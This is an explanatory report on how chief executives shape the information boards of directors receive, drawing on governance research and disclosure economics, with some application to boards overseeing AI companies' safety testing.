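# Chief executive control over the information boards use to oversee them

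## Why do boards know so little that the chief executive has not told them?

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company. In a business corporation, the shareholders elect it. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay, supervises the company's performance under them and, if necessary, replaces them. Directors also vote on the largest decisions, such as selling the company. The chief executive runs the company full time with the help of the whole staff, while the directors meet every couple of months to judge the results.

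Boards get most of the information they use to judge the chief executive through the chief executive. *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom* (Sharpe, 2013) called the chief executive the dominant and often the only source of information for outside directors, the board members whom the company does not employ. Even deep knowledge of the business may not help much. Howard Schultz, who had built Starbucks into a global chain, gave up the chief executive's job in 2000 and stayed on as chairman. He later admitted that he had missed the company's strategic mistakes while he was chairman: "I should have known more." A director who is new to the company and has only a few days a month to give it starts out knowing much less than Schultz did.

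### The directors and their time

Jones (2025) found in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* that most US public companies have eight to 12 directors and three or four committees. In the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the average board has 10.7 members and meets 7.1 times a year, down from 8.1 in 2015, according to the *2025 US Board Index* (2025), an annual count by the recruiting firm Spencer Stuart. All of these boards have an audit committee to oversee the accounts, a committee on pay and another on choosing directors.

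About 86% of the directors are independent, meaning they have no job at the company and no other material tie to it. On 65% of the boards, the chief executive is the only member who is not independent, so the only director who works at the company is the person the others supervise. The chief executive also chairs the board at 39% of companies. Chief executives tend to have more experience of the company too. The average S&P 500 chief executive has worked there for 19.9 years, while average board tenure is 7.8 years.

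Sharpe put a director's time at sixteen hours a month, a figure from a 2007 survey by the recruiting firm Korn/Ferry. Spencer Stuart (2024) surveyed 751 US directors, and those on public company boards reported an average of 242 hours a year, or about twenty a month, including travel and preparation. That estimate is uncertain, since a follow-up survey Spencer Stuart ran a year earlier, which only 95 directors answered, gave 321 hours. If 242 is about right for the largest companies too, the nine or so independent directors on an average S&P 500 board together spend about 2,200 hours a year on board work, roughly the hours of one full-time job.

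Management is in the room for much of that time. Outside directors also meet without management in executive sessions, and 81% of the directors in the 2024 survey thought they had enough time for these. Others complained that the session gets a minor slot at the end of the agenda, when people are worried about catching their flights. One of them added that the board always seemed to reach the real issues in these sessions.

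### How a board pack is made

Before each meeting, management sends the directors a board pack, the set of papers they are supposed to read beforehand. Practice varies by company, but usually the chair, the chief executive and the company secretary (the officer who handles the board's paperwork) settle the agenda, and the secretary asks the departments for papers. Staff who know the subject firsthand write the drafts, and their department heads shorten and rewrite them. Finance and legal staff check the numbers and the wording. The chief executive, alone or with the other senior managers, reads the near-final versions, asks for changes and approves them. The secretary then puts the papers in order and posts them on a secure website for the directors.

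Suppose an engineer finds that a product failed four safety tests out of fifty. The first draft of the board paper gives the number of failures and the conditions in which they occurred. The department head knows that a fix is under way, so the next draft mentions "some failures, now being addressed". By the time the paper reaches the directors, all that remains is an amber mark beside the words "product safety" on page 140. Nobody has lied, and everyone who changed the paper had a decent reason, but the directors cannot tell whether the product failed one test, four or twenty.

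The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth describes the same process in general terms in *Information, oversight and modern duty of care*, its commentary on an Australian court case of March 2026. It says information is "curated, interpreted and distilled by management before it reaches directors". Directors seldom have a formal say in how management does this. Many companies whose chief executive also chairs the board appoint a lead director, a senior independent member meant to act as a counterweight. Sharpe cites a survey of large US companies in which 29 had a lead director, but only six of those let the lead director approve the information going to the board.

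*The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, which Pantelides wrote for Board Intelligence, reports that the average board pack at companies with revenue above $600 million runs to 294 pages, up from 267 in 2023. Committee papers bring the load to nearly 600 pages a month. Board Intelligence sells board-reporting tools, so it has an interest in packs looking bad. Pantelides estimates that a director reads up to 30 pages an hour and spends three to four hours on each pack. That covers 120 pages at most, well under half of the average pack. The meeting makes up for little of what directors miss, because the average agenda leaves about 21 minutes for each item.

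ASIC, the Australian corporate regulator, has no product to sell and found packs of similar length. Its *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019) reviewed packs that financial companies had sent to their boards' risk committees. The packs averaged 293 pages overall and 703 at one company. One chair, whose directors had just received 900 pages for a round of board and committee meetings, thought 130 would have been enough.

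ASIC could not tell whether the main purpose of such large packs was to inform directors or to spare the people who write them from deciding what to leave out. Justice Michael Lee, who decided the Australian case, leaned towards the second explanation. He thought a pack can come to protect the people who prepare it, since nobody can later accuse them of omitting anything. Directors respond with what Lee called triage. They read what looks central, skim the rest, and rely on somebody who reports to the chief executive to have plainly flagged anything alarming.

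### Principals and agents

Economists call the relationship between a company's shareholders and its chief executive a principal-agent relationship. The shareholders are the principal, and the board acts for them. They hand over work to the chief executive, their agent, whose interests differ somewhat from theirs and whose conduct they cannot fully observe. Information asymmetry is the gap between what the chief executive knows about the company and what the board knows.

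Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in a 1976 paper that shaped the later field, broke down the cost of such a relationship into a sum:

agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

Monitoring costs are the principal's spending on watching the agent, and bonding costs are the agent's spending on assurances to the principal, such as an audit. Residual loss is the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

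The theory treats the board as a monitor. *Boards in Information Governance*, by Stevelman and Haan, lists the board's tasks under the theory as reviewing the chief executive's performance and pay, ruling on extraordinary transactions and scrutinising self-dealing. Each of these tasks requires information. A board can tie pay to results only if someone reports the results, and it can dismiss a chief executive for failing only once it knows about the failure. A listed company's share price gives directors one signal that management does not produce, but Stevelman and Haan consider it plainly insufficient as a benchmark. Investors also get much of their own information from management.

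### Managerial hegemony

Long before economists had this vocabulary, some writers doubted that boards monitored anybody. Their view, called managerial hegemony, is that management governs in practice and the board mostly ratifies what it is given.

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means sorted the 200 largest US companies outside finance by who controlled them, mainly by looking at share ownership. They classed 44% of the companies, with 58% of the group's combined wealth, as under management control because no owner had a stake large enough to dominate. Managers held this control through the proxy vote. Thousands of small shareholders who never attend a meeting sign a form that lets someone picked by management vote for them, so managers in effect choose the directors who are to supervise them. But Berle and Means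 inferred this from shareholdings and had not studied what directors did once elected.

For *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971), Myles Mace, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed executives and directors of US companies about what boards did in practice, rather than what the law and textbooks prescribed. He found that boards advised the company's president and acted in a crisis, such as the president's sudden death or a collapse in results. They also imposed some discipline, because a president who must face the board prepares more carefully. Mostly they did not set strategy, ask searching questions or choose the next president. The president commonly chose the directors and decided what they were told.

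By the time Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver published *Pawns or Potentates* (1989), outsiders held most of the seats on the boards of large US companies. Lorsch and MacIver sent questionnaires to directors, interviewed a smaller number and reconstructed how several boards had behaved in a crisis. They found that directors had more formal power than they could use, because the chief executive knew more than they did, set the agenda and usually chaired the meeting. Directors also held back because they thought it improper to criticise the chief executive openly or to confer without the chief executive's knowledge. In this study too, a crisis could shift power to the board.

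Mace, Lorsch and MacIver relied heavily on what directors and executives said about themselves, which limits how far their work can be trusted. They had little other evidence to use. Moran's 1979 paper, *The Relevance of Boards of Directors*, quotes a Harvard research office's admission that students of boards had depended mostly on their own experience and on hearsay, because companies would not open sensitive records. Moran's own survey of Irish directors shows how self-reports can make boards look better than they are. More than 70% said their boards made, or took an active part in, decisions on matters such as major policy and the choice of chief executive, but Moran did not see how part-time directors could really contribute at that level. The same directors were more willing to admit that the executives on the board met beforehand to prepare their case when outsiders held more of the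 seats.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Mitchell (2005) argued in *Structural Holes, CEOs, and Informational Monopolies* that boards had often been ignorant because executives had hidden or falsified the relevant information. He conceded that directors facing a lawsuit have good reason to plead ignorance, but he believed much of the ignorance was real because uninformed boards had been so common for so long.

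Stevelman and Haan think this whole picture is dated. They argue that new technology, legal duties and investor pressure have been drawing boards into deciding what the company measures and reports, rather than just ratifying it. Their account is partly a description and partly a recommendation, and it leaves open whether boards will demand the information they ought to have. Being able to require a particular number every quarter would be a real change for a board, although the people who produce the number would still work for the chief executive.

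### Access, accuracy and assimilation

Sharpe's article shows where information fails to reach the board more clearly than the idea of hegemony, which is about who has power. She divides a corporate decision into five steps: identifying a problem, analysing it, choosing a response, getting approval and carrying it out. Managers usually do everything except the approving, so they have already defined the question by the time it reaches the board. She distinguishes three informational problems within this process.

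Boards lack access when information exists but does not reach them. Many managers, for example, never show directors the performance measures they use to run the company. The information that does reach the board may be inaccurate. A chief executive who has committed the company to a plan will tend to fill the board pack with evidence for the plan, and may do so sincerely, because people overvalue whatever supports a decision they have made. Assimilation fails when directors have the right facts but do not take them in. In 2001, Tyco's board knew that the company was lending money to its executives, but it did not look into the terms or check whether the chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski, had repaid his loans.

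Australia's recent case against executives and directors of the casino operator Star Entertainment had something of all three. ASIC sued them over their handling of money-laundering risk. Customers had been using China UnionPay bank cards to get money for gambling, which the card company prohibited; ASIC put the total at more than $900 million over six years. The Federal Court found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had failed to escalate the matter properly to the board, according to ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*. Some relevant facts about the company's risks did get into the board packs, but they were sometimes in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*. The court also found against Paula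 Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, who was also company secretary, the post that normally assembles the pack.

The seven outside directors were cleared. ASIC had argued both that executives kept critical information from the board and that the board should have noticed it was missing. Corrs Chambers Westgarth observes that these two claims were hard to reconcile on the evidence. It is harder to show that directors should have seen something when the chief executive has hidden it well.

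### When the chief executive is the danger

All this is tolerable when the chief executive is honest. The board pack will lean towards optimism and directors will hear some bad news late, but they will hear it, and they will get true answers to direct questions. Sharpe believes most chief executives are honest and well-intentioned, and she values her remedies mainly as a way to correct tunnel vision.

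A dangerous chief executive, one who would use the company or its technology for ends the board exists to prevent and who conceals this, controls the evidence of the danger. The chief executive answers directors' questions or decides who will, and subordinates write the reports that directors order. Working harder in the ordinary way gains directors very little, since one who reads all 294 pages of the board pack only learns more thoroughly what the chief executive wants the board to believe. The board would receive a reassuring pack whether the company was safe or the threat was well hidden. To tell these cases apart, directors need what Sharpe calls informational autonomy, the ability to get information through channels that the chief executive does not control.

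Boards of companies that build the most capable AI find it hard to get information independently of the chief executive. Few people understand the product well enough to judge a claim about its safety, and most of those who do work for the company or a competitor. Secrecy, some of it justified by the risk of theft, further reduces the number of people who can judge such claims. The chief executive may also control the AI systems that help write the board's papers. A board that meets 7.1 times a year meets about every seven weeks, and a company can finish testing a model and release it between meetings. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour in November 2023, but he returned within days.

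In Mace's interviews, boards took charge when they learned from a crisis what the reports had left out. Discovering an accounting fraud this way is late and expensive, but the company can restate its accounts and a court can order repayment. If the concealed danger is a chief executive with a very powerful AI system, the board may no longer be able to do anything about it by the time a crisis reveals it.

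## How can a chief executive shape what directors see?

Managing the board is a normal part of a chief executive's job, and consultants advise on how to do it well. Spencer Stuart's *The four stages of the CEO-board relationship* (2026) describes directors as people whom the chief executive does not hire, cannot fire and has to influence without authority. Someone has to decide what goes into the board pack, who presents it and in what order. A chief executive with something to hide can use these decisions to conceal it, and directors who see only the result have trouble telling whether that has happened.

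### What goes in, when, and compared with what

The simplest method is to leave something out. Directors rarely have a list of everything the company measures, so they cannot notice that a measure is missing. If nine of a company's twelve product safety indicators are improving, a board paper can describe those nine accurately and omit the other three. A board can protect itself by deciding in advance which measures it will receive, because directors can more easily notice when a measure they expect is missing. According to the New Zealand magazine Management, the American agricultural company Monsanto asked its directors to review the information they received, partly to stop the company sending the same data out of habit. Such a review is useful, but it also gives the chief executive a chance to drop an unfavorable measure.

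A chief executive can use timing to control what directors see, because boards meet so seldom. A bad test result that comes in just after one meeting can wait for the next without anyone breaking a rule. A chief executive can also rush a decision. If the papers for a deal arrive the evening before the meeting and the other side wants a signature by Friday, directors have to choose between approving a deal they have not understood and taking the blame for losing it.

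Framing depends mostly on the choice of comparison. Sales growth of 6% looks good beside a budget of 4%, mediocre beside last year's 9% and alarming beside competitors' 15%. Whoever writes the paper chooses which comparison directors see. Options can be framed in the same way, since a plan looks moderate when it is presented with one reckless alternative and one timid one. Directors can ask for the comparison that the paper leaves out, and they can insist on the same comparisons every quarter so that they notice any change.

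### The agenda and the weight of paper

A chief executive can control the board's attention through the agenda, by putting long routine presentations first and leaving contentious items until directors are impatient to finish. Bowes, a practitioner quoted in Management, would allow only three items, in this order: the minutes, matters that need a decision that day, and routine business, including the chief executive's report.

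Directors could demand a different agenda, but many think that would be bad manners. Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*, an article from a Spanish business school, describes a common unwritten rule that directors defer to the chief executive on what the board should discuss. According to IMD's *Why chairs must act to broker board-CEO relations*, chairs have no authority to refuse directors' requests for information, but skilled chairs filter and prioritise them. When the chief executive also chairs the board, this filtering may extend to directors' questions about the chief executive.

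A chief executive can hide a fact from directors by giving them too much to read, as well as by giving them too little. Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo argue in *Board Overload* (2026) that overwhelmed directors fall back on mental shortcuts, question the chief executive less and stop looking for explanations beyond those they are given. Switching between cybersecurity, geopolitics and executive pay in one afternoon makes this worse. Managers who do not want directors "sniffing around" then find it easier to hide damaging information.

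In a survey cited by Shapira and colleagues, 57% of the directors who answered in 2024 had trouble finding the key messages in their board papers, up from 50% a year earlier, and 42% said managers were not upfront about bad news. The figures come from Pantelides, whose employer sells board-reporting tools. Shapira and colleagues mostly blame regulators for the overload, because they keep adding to the list of things boards must oversee. A chief executive who benefits from the overload may not have caused it, and can keep benefiting by doing nothing to reduce it.

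### Staff, advisers and private conversations

Directors learn some things by accident, when a presenter hesitates or says more than is on the slide. Rehearsal usually improves the presentation, but it also prevents many of these accidents. The chief executive's office reviews the slides, practises the likely questions and decides who will answer each one. The chief executive can also have the department head speak for the team and leave out an engineer who has doubts.

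Over several years, a chief executive can choose which executives speak to the board, as well as what they say. In 2004 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require a majority of independent directors. Kim and Lu compared companies that had to change their boards with companies that did not. At the companies that had to change, chief executives filled more of the top jobs with people they had hired or promoted, or had worked with before. Such executives may need little coaching on what to tell directors.

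Outside advisers can give a board a second opinion, but its value depends on who chose them. If the chief executive picks the consultant, writes the question, provides the data and decides whether to hire the firm again, the report mainly puts an outside firm's name on what management already believed. Shapira and colleagues think overloaded boards rely too much on outside advisers and on whoever seems to be the expert. A director can learn a lot by asking an adviser what information the adviser requested but did not get.

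A chief executive can also telephone each director before a meeting, find out their objections, answer them one at a time and give each director the account most likely to persuade them. Nobody takes minutes of these calls or compares the accounts. There are good reasons for the calls, such as letting directors ask basic questions without embarrassment. But one director whom Shapira and colleagues interviewed had seen issues move off the agenda into one-to-one talks with managers, and said the board lost the full conversation in which all the directors think about a problem together.

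### A year inside the orchestras

Researchers seldom get to watch chief executives shape what directors see. *Developing corporate governance research through qualitative methods*, a review of journal articles from 1986 to 2011, found only 78 qualitative studies based on first-hand evidence, less than 1% of published work on corporate governance. Sally Maitlis made some of the closest observations at British symphony orchestras, which gave her access for a year.

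*Decision Making in British Symphony Orchestras* (Maitlis, 1997) is a preliminary report on three orchestras. Maitlis interviewed managers and musicians, read the files and sat in on most meetings, including board meetings. One London orchestra belonged, in effect, to its players. They elected the board, held seven of its seats and employed the managing director, the orchestra's equivalent of a chief executive. Yet the managing director made most decisions about conductors, repertoire and earning money, and spoke with the orchestra's chairman every day. Most of the player directors admitted they did not understand the accounts, and left financial decisions to the managing director and the board's outside members.

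In a 2004 article, which probably drew on the same fieldwork, Maitlis analysed how chief executives influenced the boards of two symphony orchestras. Successful influence rested on four processes: exploiting key relationships, managing impressions, managing information and protecting formal authority. These processes supported one another. A chief executive who is close to the chair, for instance, can pass information to someone who will repeat it sympathetically. Better board papers would address only the management of information, not the other three processes. A study of two orchestras cannot show how common such conduct is in large companies, but Maitlis observed it directly instead of relying on people's memories.

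### Flattery, favours and the price of objecting

James Westphal, a management scholar, has spent much of his career measuring the social side of this influence. He studies ingratiation, which *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (Westphal and Stern, 2006) divides into flattery, agreeing with someone's opinions and doing them favours. People tend to like those who do these things and to feel indebted to them, sometimes even when they know they are being flattered.

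*Board games* (Westphal, 1998) surveyed chief executives and outside directors at 221 large and medium-sized US companies and combined their answers with records of strategy and pay. Chief executives used more ingratiation and persuasion on directors when structural changes had made the board more independent of management. These tactics offset the effect of the board's independence on company strategy and on the chief executive's pay. The study did not measure what directors knew, but it suggests that a chief executive who loses formal control over a board can use these tactics to regain some of it.

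People who become directors may also be unusually willing to defer to chief executives. Westphal and Stern surveyed managers and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies and found that managers who ingratiated themselves with their own chief executive were more likely to join other boards on which that chief executive sat. They also describe an earlier study by Westphal and Khanna of directors who had helped to limit a chief executive's power, for example by changing the board's structure. Directors at other companies then invited them to fewer informal meetings and asked for their advice less often.

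Zhang, Fadil and Baynard (2015) argue in *Understanding board-CEO power dependency perspective under symbolic management* that information is central to a board's dependence on its chief executive. They theorize that giving boards more control over pay or strategy tends to produce symbolic gestures, and that reducing the board's dependence on the chief executive for information works better.

### When every director thinks the others are content

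Directors sometimes have worrying information and do nothing with it. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a group whose members privately share a view while each believes the others do not. Stanford Social Innovation Review explains a study of company boards with the story of Mary Seawell, vice president of a small Denver charity in the 1990s. She sat through months of meetings about running an illegal needle exchange, thinking she was the only one who objected. When she finally voiced her objection, several others agreed at once.

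*Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (Westphal and Bednar, 2005) surveyed outside directors at more than 200 medium-sized US companies. When a company was doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their doubts about its strategy. They were then less likely to voice those doubts, and the board was less likely to change the strategy. The effect was stronger on boards whose outside directors had different backgrounds and few friendships with one another. Benoît Monin, a Stanford psychologist who also studies this bias, found this surprising because the usual explanation for a silent board is that its members are too close.

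This silence can arise without any action by the chief executive, but private briefings can prolong it. If five of nine directors each mention the same worry to the chief executive by telephone, only the chief executive knows that a majority is worried. Westphal suggests having directors write down their reservations anonymously for someone to read out, or appointing one of them to argue the opposite case. Either would show directors whether others share their reservations, but neither would reveal a danger that none of them has heard of.

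### How bad news softens on the way up

Bad news also gets left out without anyone intending to deceive the board, as when a department head shortens a draft because a fix is under way. These losses compound from one level to the next. If each of four layers of management leaves out one in five of the worrying details it has, the board receives about 41% of the original details (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

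Chief executives suffer from this too. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) used surveys of chief executives, other top managers and directors from 2001 to 2007. The more people flattered and agreed with the chief executive, the less likely the company was to change its strategy when results were poor. The poor results could then persist, which may eventually have made the chief executive more likely to be dismissed. This counts against the idea that chief executives always arrange the agreement around them for their own benefit. The study measured flattery and agreement, not what was left out of reports, so it is only indirect evidence of softening.

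A board that suspects deliberate distortion could compare the version of a report that reached the chief executive with the version the directors received. If both play down problems, the softening happened lower down, and the chief executive may be nearly as badly informed as the board. If the chief executive received a list of failures and the directors received a reassuring sentence, someone at the top made the change. Deliberate distortion should also cluster in subjects where the chief executive has something to lose, whereas innocent softening should affect most subjects to some degree.

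Comparing an earlier version with the one directors see is possible only if someone outside the chief executive's control kept the earlier version. The comparison can also miss the chief executive's influence, because a chief executive can make it known that bad news should not arrive in writing. Staff then tone down the bad news themselves, perhaps sincerely, and there is no record of the chief executive changing anything.

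### Twelve failures become a green mark

In an invented example, an AI company puts a new model through 200 safety runs, and it fails 12. Nine of the failures occur in the 20 runs where the model has access to the company's own computer systems, and three occur in the other 180. The previous model failed four of 200 runs. A week after the new model's results, the company lowers its required pass rate from 95% to 90%.

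| What the paper contains | What has been lost | A question that would recover it |
|---|---|---|
| "94% pass" | Which runs failed, and how badly. The failure rate was 45% with access to company systems and under 2% without it. | What did the model do in each of the 12 failures, and what did those runs have in common? |
| "Within threshold" | The pass rate itself, and the fact that it would have missed the old requirement. | What is the threshold, who set it, and when did it last change? |
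| A green mark on a dashboard | Any sense of direction. Every result from no failures to 20 gets the same mark, so the rise from four to 12 disappears. | What were the numbers behind this mark for the last few models, and what result would have turned it amber? |

Each version of the result is true. The manager who replaced "94%" with "within threshold" may have been following a template, and the new requirement may have had a technical reason. A chief executive who wanted a green mark would have to interfere only once, when the company set the threshold, and everyone else could go on reporting honestly. An AI system writing the summary could turn the test log into a green mark in a single step.

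If the questions and answers pass through the same managers, the answers may lose the same details. A director would do better to go through the log of the 12 failures with the person who ran the tests, though this works only if the log is complete and that person feels free to talk.

### Why an honest chief executive would not be enough

Directors would know too little even without these methods. In *Are boards designed to fail?*, Boivie, Bednar, Aguilera and Andrus (2016) reviewed the research on whether boards can monitor management. They treated a board as a group that has to obtain, process and share information, and thought it unlikely that the boards of most large companies could do this continuously, even with able and motivated members.

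*Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (FM magazine, 2016), by three of the same researchers, describes the ten barriers and puts the number of articles examined at almost 300. Three barriers concern the individual director: the amount of other work they have, its complexity and how little it resembles the company's business. Two are the company's size and complexity. The other five concern the board itself. Large boards are harder to coordinate, and their members feel less responsible for the work. Boards that rarely meet do not learn to work together. Diverse boards can draw on more kinds of knowledge but may take longer to build trust, which fits what Westphal and Bednar found. Directors also defer to the chief executive, and a powerful chief executive influences the agenda and the choice of directors while serving as the board's "conduit" to the company.

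In 2015, for example, General Electric had revenue of $117 billion and more than 300,000 employees, in businesses that included aviation, health care, water treatment and finance. Its part-time directors attended 13 board meetings that year, far more than the average board holds. Even with a scrupulous chief executive, they could not have known most of what was happening in the company. Boivie and colleagues conclude that some companies may be "too big to monitor", in a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist.

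All ten barriers can arise under an honest chief executive, so a board's lack of information is not a sign that its chief executive is dishonest. Some of the authors' remedies would help less against a chief executive who was hiding something. For example, they suggest putting more of the company's executives on the board. These executives would know the business, but they would also work for the chief executive.

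Boivie and colleagues are pessimistic about directors' ability to monitor a whole company all the time, but a board worried about one danger has a narrower job. They also think directors can overcome the barriers for short periods, such as when they consider an acquisition or replace the chief executive. Directors need a reason to begin such a period of close scrutiny if they are to use it against a dangerous chief executive.

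## When does a chief executive gain by hiding information, and can a board read the silence?

If the chief executive has a number that would answer the board's question but does not show it, directors might have a reason to ask why and look more closely. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly by considering sellers who know more about their goods than customers do. In the simplest case, a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news.

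### The box with no label

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Customers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six", customers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects this reasoning does best to print the true number.

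Milgrom (1981) got the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is very bad, so the salesman discloses everything. Economists call this unravelling. The firm with the best news discloses it, which makes silence look worse for the rest. The firm with the second-best news then discloses too, and so on.

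A board could copy these customers. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company tells the board that a new model failed "no more than 20" of its 200 safety runs. Directors should take that to mean 20. If the board paper gives no number, they should assume far more failures. A chief executive who knows the board thinks this way will report even a poor result, because the board would otherwise assume a worse one. The policy's only drawback for directors is that it is somewhat impolite.

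However, boardrooms often do not meet the conditions for unravelling. Milgrom's buyer must be able to tell that something is missing, and directors often cannot. The two sides must also agree on which news is good. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how disclosure can break down when the sender is unsure what the audience wants. For example, a chief executive who does not know whether directors will see a sudden jump in a model's hacking ability as a product or a threat may say nothing for now.

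Grossman could rule out lying because customers can check the claim after the sale. A diamond seller guarantees the weight, and the buyer returns a stone that turns out to be too light. Where quality is hard to check, the seller can offer a warranty against breakdown instead, and customers should distrust anyone who offers less than full coverage. A board could similarly ask the chief executive to agree to forfeit pay if a concealed problem comes out later. A chief executive with nothing to hide loses little by agreeing, but neither does one who expects to be out of the board's reach by the time the problem comes out.

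### Hiding among the ignorant

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Dye argued that they can do so because investors cannot be sure a manager has a forecast, and so cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

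Suppose one new AI model in five is unsafe, and a test would reveal which. If directors know that the chief executive always has the result by the time the board meets, they can infer from silence that the model is unsafe, because a chief executive with a safe model would say so. Now suppose that only half the tests finish in time. Out of 100 models, 50 have no result yet, 40 have passed and their chief executives say so, and 10 have failed and their chief executives say nothing. Boards hear nothing about 60 models, but only 10 of those chief executives are hiding a result, so a board that treated silence as proof of concealment would be wrong five times out of six.

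Silence is still mildly bad news. Of the 60 models, 20 are unsafe (the 10 that failed and 10 of the untested ones), so the risk that a model is unsafe rises from 20% to 33%. Few boards would dismiss anyone over that increase, though several such signals together might count for more.

Real test results come in degrees, so a chief executive has to decide how bad a result must be before it is worth hiding. Suppose a safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the chief executive wants the board's estimate of it to be as high as possible. If there is a 50% chance that the chief executive has the score, the best policy is to report anything above about 41 and hide the rest. A board that hears nothing will then estimate about 41, so hiding a score of 30 raises the board's estimate by about 11 points. If the board is 90% sure that the chief executive has the score, the cut-off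 falls to about 24.

Directors therefore gain by making it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance. They can fix test dates in advance, and ask whether a test has finished before asking for the results. They could also ask the staff who ran it, though that brings its own difficulties. A dangerous chief executive might let tests run late, or ask not to see the results until after the board meeting, in order to tell the board truthfully that he or she doesn't know them.

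Schaefer (2022) added leaks to Dye's model. Leaks make bad news harder to hide, and even a leak that does not contain the news itself can discipline a manager. But where leaks are common, a board that hears nothing has more reason to think nothing is wrong, which gives managers with bad news more reason to withhold it. In the example above, suppose half of the 10 hidden failures leak. Boards now hear nothing about 55 models, of which 15 are unsafe, so the risk that such a model is unsafe is 27% instead of 33%. A board that sets up a staff hotline and hears nothing from it is right to feel slightly reassured, but a chief executive who can suppress reports to the hotline benefits from that reassurance.

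Outside information can also encourage a manager to disclose. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models a manager facing investors who have their own information. The manager still discloses only sufficiently good news, but more public information can lead to more disclosure, contrary to common intuition. Both this model and Schaefer's concern the stock market, where many people trade on what they know and the price falls at once if a manager stays silent. A board has about ten members and no market price, so the directors have to penalise silence themselves.

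### What the chief executive gets for talking

In these models, managers disclose only to influence what other people believe. Boards also give advice, and they need information to do it well. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira built a model around this in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). A chief executive has to choose a project and first decides whether to share what they know with the board. An informed board gives better advice, but it is also a more effective monitor and may take the decision away. The model has five quantities:

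- **g** is the chief executive's bias, the distance between the project they would choose and the one that is best for shareholders. The unknown fact on which the best choice depends lies somewhere between 0 and 1.
- **b** is the private benefit of control, or how much the chief executive values making the decision, apart from how the project turns out.
- **I** is the board's independence, from 0 to 1. A more independent board finds it less costly to overrule the chief executive.
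- **σM²** is the chief executive's average squared error when choosing without the board's advice.
- **σε²** is the average squared error that remains after the board's advice.

If b is greater than σε², the chief executive shares information only when the board's independence is at most

I′ = (σM² − σε²) / (σε²(b − σε²))

Multiplying out gives I × σε² × (b − σε²) ≤ σM² − σε². The right-hand side is the value of the advice, measured by how much it reduces the chief executive's error. The left-hand side is what the chief executive expects to lose by letting an informed board monitor the decision. It grows with the board's independence and with the value the chief executive places on control.

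The bias g determines σε², even though it does not appear in the formula, because it limits how much the board and the chief executive can believe each other. The board's advice is cheap talk, meaning messages that nobody can verify and that do not directly affect the sender's payoff. A board that thinks its chief executive overspends will be tempted to recommend a lower figure than it believes is right, and the chief executive expects this and adjusts. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the adviser can then credibly name only a range, and that the ranges get wider as the two sides' interests diverge.

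With g = 0.05, the board can credibly distinguish three ranges, which cover about 13%, 33% and 53% of the scale. Its advice cuts the average squared error from σM² = 0.0833 to σε² = 0.0159. If b = 10, then

I′ = (0.0833 − 0.0159) / (0.0159 × (10 − 0.0159)) ≈ 0.42

This chief executive would tell everything to a board with independence of 0.4 and nothing to one with 0.5. If b = 20, the threshold halves to about 0.21. If b = 1, the threshold is 4.3, so the chief executive shares information with any board, because independence cannot exceed 1. These values of b are large; at b = 10, the chief executive values control at 120 times the loss from choosing with no advice.

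The threshold also falls quickly as bias grows:

| Bias (g) | Error after advice (σε²) | Threshold if b = 1 | Threshold if b = 10 | Threshold if b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | Shares with any board | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | Shares with any board | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 or more | 0.0833 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A chief executive who does not want advice

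Adams and Ferreira were writing about managers who favor the wrong investments, so applying their model to a chief executive who would misuse the company's technology extends it. Such a person's goals are very different from the board's, so g is large. If the technology is powerful enough, controlling it may be worth more to them than anything the board could advise them about, so b is large too.

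A large bias, g, or a large b is enough to end the sharing. When g reaches 1/4, the board can no longer say anything that the chief executive would believe. Advice then no longer reduces the error, which stays at 0.0833, so the chief executive has no motive to share. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) uses the same mathematics and also gets a quarter of the scale. At 1/12, where a footnote in Adams and Ferreira's paper puts the cutoff, the number of credible ranges only falls from three to two. A large b has nearly the same effect even when the bias is small. With g = 0.05 and b = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.004, so the chief executive would confide only in a board with almost no independence.

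A dangerous chief executive would still talk to the board, since a sudden silence would attract attention. They could be open about sales, hiring and ordinary technical trouble, where they may want help, and conceal only the plan that the board would stop. Directors could then receive a great deal of candid information and still learn nothing about the danger. The model does not cover this case because its chief executive has only one piece of information to share or withhold.

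### Would a friendlier board hear about the danger?

In the model, shareholders may do better with a friendlier board. For example, if b = 10 and g = 0.05, cutting the board's independence from 0.5 to 0.4 means that the board becomes informed. Researchers have since tested on real boards whether independence reduces what directors learn.

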